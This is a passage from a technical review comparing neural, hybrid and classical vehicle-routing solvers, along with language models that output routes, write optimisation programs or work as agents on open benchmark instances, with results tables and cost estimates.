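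With beam search, SEAFormer beat OR-Tools by 4% to 7% on all four problems with 1,000 customers, but the researchers had stopped OR-Tools early. On the problem with time windows, they also ran HGS, which found routes with an average length of 142.6, compared with 145.2 for SEAFormer with beam search and 149.7 without. HGS took ten hours for 100 instances, while SEAFormer without beam search took one minute. On 60 standard time-window instances with 1,000 customers, SEAFormer's gap to the best known solutions was 9.1%, or 7.4% with beam search, compared with 47.3% for POMO.

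The evidence is more favourable for routes with charging stops. HGS does not support them, so Nasehi and colleagues took its ordinary routes and added a stop whenever a van's battery ran low. With 1,000 customers, the repaired routes were 13% longer than SEAFormer's, because a late detour to a charger is often much longer than an early one. This shows the benefit of planning for charging from the start, which a classical heuristic designed for electric vans could also do. On 16 library instances with charging stops and more than 100 customers, SEAFormer's solutions with beam search were 6.5% above the best known.

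OR-Tools was the only classical baseline for direction-dependent costs, although PyVRP also accepts them. The test was also mild, since the researchers made some trips up to 20% longer in one direction and the difference can be much larger on real street networks.

### Networks that tell a classical solver where to work

A network can also help a classical solver by supplying its starting routes. Bi and colleagues tested this with LKH-3 in one comparison on instances with 50 customers and time windows. With the same time budget, LKH-3 failed on 60.66% of instances when it started from random routes and on 0.20% when it started from routes built by a network.

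Other hybrids use the network throughout the search. In Li, Yan and Wu (2021), *Learning to Delegate for Large-scale Vehicle Routing*, a transformer chooses which part of a plan to improve next. The method, called L2D, works as follows:

1. Start with a complete plan and form groups of neighbouring routes.
2. For each group, predict how long its routes would be after a classical solver had reworked them.
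3. Send the group with the largest predicted saving to the classical solver.
4. Put the new routes into the plan and repeat.

*Revisiting Learning to Delegate* (2026) describes the same use of predicted costs in Learning to Delegate (L2D), which made classical solvers 10 to 100 times faster on problems with 500 to 3,000 customers. But solving was only 1.5 to 2 times faster when the network chose the groups of customers than when they were chosen at random or by a simple rule. Most of the improvement therefore came from splitting the problem, which needs no learning.

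In *Learning to Segment for Vehicle Routing Problems*, Ouyang, Li and colleagues (2025) present L2Seg, which uses a neural network to shrink the problem. During a long search, most links in a plan stop changing, yet the solver keeps re-evaluating them. L2Seg predicts which links are still likely to change and freezes the stretches between them. For example, a frozen stretch of ten customers with a total demand of 45 becomes one or two points with the same total demand. The classical solver improves the smaller problem's solution, and L2Seg then restores the original customers. Ouyang and colleagues prove that any valid solution to the smaller problem gives a valid solution to the original, and that shortening the smaller solution also shortens the original plan.

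L2Seg learns from the links that a classical solver changed. Choosing well matters more for L2Seg than for L2D. On 2,000 customers, large neighbourhood search alone produced routes with a total length of 44.92, and adding L2Seg reduced this to 43.42. When Ouyang and colleagues instead picked the changeable links at random and froze the rest, the total was at least 46.24, which is worse than freezing no links.

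The table compares total distances on random CVRP instances.

| Solver | Type | 1,000 customers | 2,000 customers | 5,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGS, 5 minutes | Classical | 41.20 | 57.20 | 126.20 |
| Large neighbourhood search | Classical | 42.44 | 57.62 | 126.58 |
| LEHD | End to end | 43.96 | 61.58 | 138.20 |
| SIL | End to end | 42.00 | 57.10 | 123.10 |
| L2D | Hybrid | 42.07 | 57.44 | 126.48 |
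| L2Seg with L2D | Hybrid | 41.23 | 56.05 | 121.87 |

The best hybrid's routes were 1% to 2% shorter than those of SIL, the best end-to-end solver in the comparison. With 5,000 customers, the hybrid took about five minutes per instance and SIL took six, although SIL's results come from an earlier paper. With 1,000 customers, SIL had only about half as much time as the hybrid. Both beat the five-minute HGS run on 5,000 customers, but HGS is a weak baseline at this size, and the comparison does not include AILS-II.

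Hybrids also have an advantage when there are more constraints, because the classical solver still checks every change. On problems with 1,000 customers and time windows, L2Seg combined with L2D produced routes 3.4% shorter than those of HGS in two minutes. But plain large neighbourhood search was 2.5% better than HGS, so the networks added only about one percentage point.

L2Seg helps weak solvers more than strong ones. In a test with large vehicles and 2,000 customers, it shortened LKH-3's routes by 2.9% but L2D's by only 0.8%. Ouyang and colleagues leave combining it with HGS to future work, so it is not yet known whether L2Seg would improve the strongest classical solvers.

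FOVEA, a hybrid described in *Recasting the Destroy Step of Large Neighborhood Search as Dense Segmentation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), uses an image network instead of a transformer. It draws the current plan on a grid of 128 × 128 cells. The network marks the cells whose customers a classical solver should reconsider, and the solver then repairs that part of the plan. The network's input stays the same size whether the map has a thousand customers or a million.

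On set X from CVRPLIB, the hybrid FOVEA had a gap of 0.88% after 200 seconds, compared with 1.04% for L2D and 2.41% for random selection. HGS did better, with a gap of 0.19%, and LEHD did much worse, with 2.71% after EvoReal's extra training. On the largest instances, which have up to a million customers, FOVEA's routes were on average 6.1% longer than those of FILO2, a classical solver made for such sizes.

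Liu and colleagues tested how much the network contributes by replacing it with a simple rule that selects a connected region of the same grid. They scored solvers by the gap accumulated over the whole run, so improving the plan early lowers the score. On set X, arranging customers by location instead of by their number in the list reduced the simple rule's score by 37%. Replacing the rule with the network reduced it by another 9%. As with L2D, most of the gain comes from dividing the map sensibly.

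### Competitions and software in use

Liu and colleagues work in the supply chain division of the Chinese retailer JD.com, so their paper is evidence of industrial interest in hybrids. Its results come from generated and library instances and therefore don't establish savings on real deliveries.

Similar combinations have done well in competitions with data from real operations. In the dynamic part of the EURO Meets NeurIPS 2022 vehicle routing competition, orders arrived during the day, and a solver had to decide which to send out at once and which to hold back. The winning team trained a model to give each waiting order a value, and a version of HGS used these values to select orders and plan the routes. The learned values helped the solver account for orders still to come. In the static part, where all orders were known in advance, the best solver was an implementation of HGS that later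 became PyVRP.

Entrants in Amazon's 2021 Last Mile Routing Research Challenge had to predict the routes that experienced drivers would take, which are often not the shortest. Cook, Helsgaun and Stephan Held won by extracting rules from past routes, such as the order in which drivers visit delivery zones, and adding them to a local search. Companies can therefore learn from their data without using a neural network to build the routes.

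NVIDIA's cuOpt uses hand-written heuristics, including local search and an evolutionary method, so its speed is not evidence for learned solvers. NVIDIA advertises large speed-ups and record solutions on standard routing instances, but these are a vendor's claims about its own product. Running cuOpt and a learned solver on the same graphics card would at least avoid comparing times across different kinds of processor.

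## Language models that write the solver instead of being it

The earlier sections covered networks designed specifically for combinatorial problems. A general language model can tackle the same problems in three ways. It can be the solver, reading the customers' coordinates as text and writing out a route. It can write a solver, a program that then runs on any number of instances without the model. Or it can work as an agent on a single instance, writing code, running it and revising it until it has a good answer or runs out of time.

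### A language model that outputs the route

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, to solve seven types of problem directly. The input describes the problem in words, lists the data and adds a hint. For the TSP, the hint is each city's two nearest neighbours and their distances, and the output is a line of text with the order of the cities and the tour length.

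The method has three steps:

1. Classical solvers such as LKH solve 500,000 instances of each problem, and the model learns to predict the text of their solutions.
2. Reinforcement learning continues on at most 3,200 further instances. The model samples several answers to each, and the reward rises with every constraint an answer meets and with its quality.
3. At run time the model writes eight answers, and the best valid one counts.

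The quality part of the reward is α/(1 + G), where G is the gap as a fraction and α is a fixed weight, so a gap of 10% gives 0.91α and a gap of 2% gives 0.98α. As in POMO, training compares each answer with the average for the same instance.

Reinforcement learning was necessary because, after the supervised step, the model often broke constraints by a small margin, for example by overloading a vehicle. Jiang and colleagues' model writes free text, without the mask that prevents such violations in the attention model. The table shows the share of valid answers after each step and the final gap.

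| Problem | Valid, supervised only | Valid, after reinforcement learning | Valid, best of eight | Gap, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP | 89% | 91% | 100% | 1.07% |
| Orienteering | 54% | 92% | 100% | 1.85% |
| CVRP | 59% | 80% | 100% | 4.53% |
| Independent set | 80% | 83% | 94% | 1.04% |
| Vertex cover | 98% | 98% | 100% | 1.29% |
| Flow-shop scheduling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.03% |
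| Job-shop scheduling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8.20% |

Much larger models did far worse without this training. GPT-4o gave valid tours for 39% of the TSP instances, with an average gap of 34%, and the reasoning model o1 gave valid tours for 54%, with a gap of 276%. Both models are old, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The instances were small, and the gaps grew with size. On the TSP, the gap rose from 0.14% with 10 to 30 cities to 1.34% with 70 to 100. On the CVRP, it rose from 1.7% to 7.2%, worse than the 6.1% gap of a simple classical construction rule on the same instances. An answer took about ten seconds on average. POMO, which has less than 1/5,000 as many parameters, had a gap of 0.14% on random maps of 100 cities and took about six milliseconds per map.

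In return, the language model is convenient, because a user can describe a problem in words and nobody has to design a mask or a context vector. But each problem still needed half a million solved instances, so the approach depends on already having a good classical solver.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a method in which DeepSeek-V3, another language model, writes programs. It found valid solutions for 98% of TSP instances and 84% of CVRP instances, but with gaps of 30% and 36%. In that comparison, using a language model as the solver worked much better than having one write a solver. The result depended on how well the models of the time could program, and that ability has changed quickly.

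### One prompt, one program

Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, tested newer models on problems from operations research, the study of how to run things like warehouses and factories efficiently. The problems were deciding how much to order each period (inventory control), which waiting job a machine should handle next (queueing), and which products to offer (assortment). None of them is a routing problem.

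Baek gave each model a single prompt that described the problem mathematically and gave broad ranges for its parameters, but suggested no method. The model could run Python for up to an hour in total, without access to solvers such as Gurobi. It then had to return a program that could handle any instance of the problem and take about 30 seconds to prepare each solution. Baek ran the program on the test instances only after it was final.

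The table compares the results of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the best result that earlier papers reported for each instance, including exact solutions where these existed. "No worse" means better than that result or within 0.1% of it.

| Problem | Instances | Average gain | No worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory, fixed delivery time | 19 | +1.27% | 94.7% |
| Inventory, random delivery time | 7 | +0.60% | 100% |
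| Inventory, two suppliers | 6 | −0.03% | 83.3% |
| Inventory, warehouse and ten shops | 2 | +11.21% | 100% |
| Queueing, two small types of network | 7 | 0.00% | 100% |
| Queueing, jobs that revisit machines | 6 | +5.00% | 83.3% |
| Assortment, three types | 3,393 | 0.00% | 100% |

A gain of zero is the best possible result where the older method was already exact. The 5% gain in queueing is the most relevant to learned solvers, because the strongest earlier method there was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning separately for each instance. A single program written by a language model performed better on average than six of these networks.

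The program for fixed delivery times shows what the model contributed. In this problem, orders take several periods to arrive and customers who find the shelf empty are lost. The program estimates the stock that will be left just before a new order arrives, as an average *m* and a variance *v*, and then orders:

q = min(q_max, max(0, T − m − γ√v))

Here q_max is the largest order allowed, and the program sets the target T and γ for each instance by simulation. With T = 20, m = 12, v = 4 and γ = −0.5, it orders 20 − 12 + 1 = 9 units. A negative γ adds a buffer when the future stock is uncertain.

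With γ = 0, this becomes a previously published rule. The earlier paper that Baek took the instances from had not tested that rule, so some of the gain may come from a weak set of baselines. Baek concludes that the model adapted and tuned known ideas and found no major new principle. A model trained without the existing literature might do much worse, but that would be hard to test.

Users of this method still have to define a sensible class of problems. When Baek asked for one program to cover all kinds of queueing network, that program performed substantially worse than programs written for each kind. This limit resembles the trouble neural networks have outside their training distribution.

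Language models quickly got better at writing these programs. On six small inventory instances with known optima, the program from GPT-5.1 (released November 2025) had costs 30% to 79% above the optimum. The excess was 1.7% to 3.3% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and at most 0.14% for GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026). The weak programs that o4-mini wrote for *FrontierCO* in 2025 are therefore poor evidence of what language models can write now.

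### An agent on one open problem

MIPLIB is the standard library of test problems for solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX. Local-MIP's *MIPLIB Benchmark Records* defines an open MIPLIB instance as one for which nobody has proved a solution optimal. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) selected ten open instances and gave each to a single agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Rybin prompted each agent to find the best possible lower and upper bounds and to design its own specialised algorithms.

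The runs averaged about 30 minutes across this and several other problem libraries. The agents could search the web and used open-source linear-programming code for parts of the work. Rybin chose problems for which the benchmark websites listed no optimal solution, but a few already had one published elsewhere.

Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) lists five of the MIPLIB results:

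| Instance | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| assign1-10-4 | Proved optimal | 11 minutes |
| bppc6-06 | Proved optimal | 20 minutes |
| bab3 | Proved optimal | 34 minutes |
| momentum3 | Better solution and better bound | 150 minutes |
| comp12-2idx | No progress | 150 minutes |

One of the three solved instances, bab3, is a vehicle routing problem about organising work teams, with 393,800 variables and 23,069 constraints.

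Three of these results are proofs of optimality, which no end-to-end network in the earlier sections can give. In 2019, Gurobi found a solution with value 208 to the packing problem bppc6-06 after about 11 hours on 48 processor threads. Astra took 20 minutes to prove that no better solution exists, so the two times are for different tasks.

Rybin's title is broader than the evidence. We can't tell from ten hand-picked problems how many of MIPLIB's open instances an agent would close, and two of the five listed above stayed open. Ordinary methods also still make progress on some open instances. Local-MIP, a local search designed by people, found new best solutions for ten of them, though this doesn't prove those solutions optimal. Even so, three proofs in about an hour altogether, on problems that commercial solvers had failed to solve for years, are a much stronger result than any network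 in this report has achieved against a leading solver.

According to Rybin, Anthropic had reported similar MIPLIB results two weeks earlier with 300 agents running Claude Fable 5.2. Rybin's runs suggest that such problems don't require that many agents.

Variation in an agent's results from one run to the next also matters. *Fable 5 vs. GPT-5.6 Sol on an NP-Hard Problem* (Azam, 2026) tested this on an unpublished problem from a student competition. The task is to connect hundreds of sites in three French cities with cable, using loops that start and end at a hub. This resembles vehicle routing from several depots, with at most 30 stops on a loop and distances that depend on direction.

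With 30 minutes per run, three runs of Claude Fable 5 gave total lengths between 32,197 and 32,516, and three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol gave lengths between 33,581 and 35,539. Azam then repeated the test with a mode that keeps the agent working towards a stated goal. Four of the six results improved, but the other two were bad enough to make both models' averages worse. One of them ended at 39,371, 23% longer than the best result overall. A company that relied on one such run could get a poor plan without noticing, unless it also ran an ordinary solver.

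### Routing records in 2026

The best routing evidence comes from a public contest on large CVRP instances. In January 2026, CVRPLIB released 100 new instances with 1,000 to 10,000 customers and gave teams 30 days to improve the best known solutions, with no limit on computing power. The starting solutions came from leading classical solvers. The organisers planned to run each solver, including AILS-II, for about five processor-days per instance. These solutions are a much harder baseline than the short HGS runs in many papers on learned solvers.

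*The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge* reports that teams submitted 1,932 improvements, and it singles out algorithm discovery with the help of language models as a promising direction. The number covers all teams and methods, and one instance could be improved many times by tiny amounts, so it does not measure the size of the gains or the share due to language models.

Several research systems let a language model rewrite one part of a classical solver. AILS-AHD keeps the search of AILS-II but has the model evolve the rules for removing customers (*How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, 2026). *Enhancing CVRP Solver through LLM-driven Automatic Heuristic Design* (2026), which introduced the system, lists new best-known solutions for CVRPLIB instances. These records are notable because AILS-II is the strongest solver for large instances in the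 survey by Ba and colleagues. Other systems use a language model to rewrite parts of HGS and of large neighbourhood search.

*Automated Large-scale CVRP Solver Design via LLM-assisted Flexible MCTS* (2026) reports solvers that beat both HGS and a version of HGS that splits large instances into parts on CVRPLIB. The language model worked within a sequence of steps that experts took from HGS, which kept the programs stable but limited how different they could be. All these systems get their basic structure from people's earlier work on heuristics.

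The records from November 2026 show a similar mixture. CVRPLIB's *Updates* (2026) lists 14 improvements on the plain CVRP between November 4 and 25. The independent researcher Irfan Mahmutogullari submitted six of them on one day. They came from "AI-assisted local re-optimization", which improved parts of the previous best solutions with exact solving and HGS. The entry includes no explanation of what the AI did. There are far more records for problems with time windows, and most of those are credited to classical methods or a team's own solver.

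Such records also differ by very little. One submitter improved the record for an instance with 8,388 customers three times during the month, reducing the total distance from 3,352,664 to 3,352,570, or by 0.003%. Improvements this small matter for research, but a delivery company would not notice them.

For companies, handling unusual rules may matter more. Zhang et al. (2026), in *An Agentic Framework with LLMs for Solving Complex Vehicle Routing Problems*, had four cooperating agents write code for 60 routing problems, from standard ones to practical variants. Nearly all the code ran and produced valid solutions, with quality comparable to that of carefully designed algorithms. Learned solvers need extra layers or new training when a new kind of rule appears, whereas these agents write the rule into the program.

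### Why the written program gets further

A program can run a long search with very little computation per step. Writing one token, roughly a short word or part of one, takes a language model about two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 14 billion operations for Jiang and colleagues' model. Checking a 2-opt move takes a few dozen operations, so the same amount of arithmetic could check several hundred million moves. Graphics cards do the model's arithmetic more efficiently than a processor would, but nowhere near enough to make up the difference.

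A program also has loops and memory, so unlike a construction network it can keep a thousand candidate tours, undo a bad choice and run longer on a harder instance. The language model has to write the search algorithm, which it can learn to do from textbooks and existing code, but it doesn't have to run the search in its own layers.

Anyone can check a route by adding up its length and comparing each vehicle's load with its capacity, even if a network produced the route. But if an agent's program overloads a vehicle, the agent can also find the faulty line, correct it and run the program again. People can read the code too, which is how Baek traced the inventory rule back to an earlier one.

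Written code can also transfer across instance sizes, because a rule such as 2-opt is the same for 100 cities and for 100,000, whereas a network's attention spreads over more cities as the map grows. But a program can still be too slow on large instances, as probably happened in *FrontierCO*, so a model that writes a solver needs practice instances of realistic size, much as a network needs suitable training data.

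### What it costs

Writing a solver is cheap if the program gets enough use. GPT-5.6 Sol took 598 seconds to write its program for inventory with fixed delivery times, and the program then needed about 3 seconds to prepare a policy for each instance. Baek also had the model work on the 19 instances one at a time, which took 2,248 seconds each on average:

one program: 598 + 19 × 3 = 655 seconds, or 11 minutes

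one by one: 19 × 2,248 = 42,712 seconds, or almost 12 hours

The average gains were nearly the same, at 1.27% for the single program and 1.32% for separate work. Training a neural network for this task took far more computing time. In the earlier study that Baek used for comparison, testing each group of training settings took about 24 processor-hours, and the tuning procedure tried about 250 groups, or about 6,000 processor-hours in total.

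Separate work helped more on the two instances with a warehouse and ten shops, where the gain was 23% instead of 11%. So an agent is most useful when a single instance is worth a lot, such as choosing depot locations for the next ten years.

Using an agent to produce each plan is slow and expensive for daily routing. At 30 minutes per plan, a company with 100 depots would need 50 hours of agent time every day. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If an agent read a million tokens and wrote 200,000 for each plan, that would cost $16 per depot, or $1,600 a day. HGS would produce good plans in a few minutes on an ordinary processor, and a learned solver such as ReLD would produce somewhat longer routes in under a second.

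A program that only has to be written once is easier to justify. Sakana AI spent $1,300 on computing when its agent won a live optimisation programming contest against 804 people. If a program cost that much to write and solved 10,000 instances, it would cost 13 cents per instance, plus the cost of running it.

### Where the planning happens

When a language model writes a program that finds a route, the program does the looking ahead. A tree search, for example, explicitly compares alternatives. Researchers have not found LEHD doing this. But a tree search in the code is not evidence that the language model compares routes internally.

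The agents seem to plan their own work. To prove a packing optimal, an agent has to choose a line of argument, write code for it and notice when it fails, and the early steps are useful only because of the later ones. Rybin reports that the answers combined custom heuristics, tree searches and specially designed proofs, which is more than running one standard method. But we can't tell from a good result how much of the method the model worked out and how much it recalled or found on the web. Azam's problem was unpublished, so the models had to at least adapt known methods to a new task.

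The model Jiang and colleagues trained is closer to the networks in the earlier sections, since it writes each stop without running a search. Its gaps grow on larger instances, which suggests that it doesn't plan whole routes well, although nobody has probed it for shorter plans. Writing out the reasoning didn't help much in early 2025 either. In one TSP example from Jiang and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a long chain of steps, got stuck several times and failed to find a good tour.

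A direct test would give a current model the same routing instances twice, once with permission to run code and once without. If it found good routes only when it could run code, its skill would lie mainly in designing searches. Good routes without code, on maps too large to solve by local rules, would be much better evidence that the model itself can plan a route.
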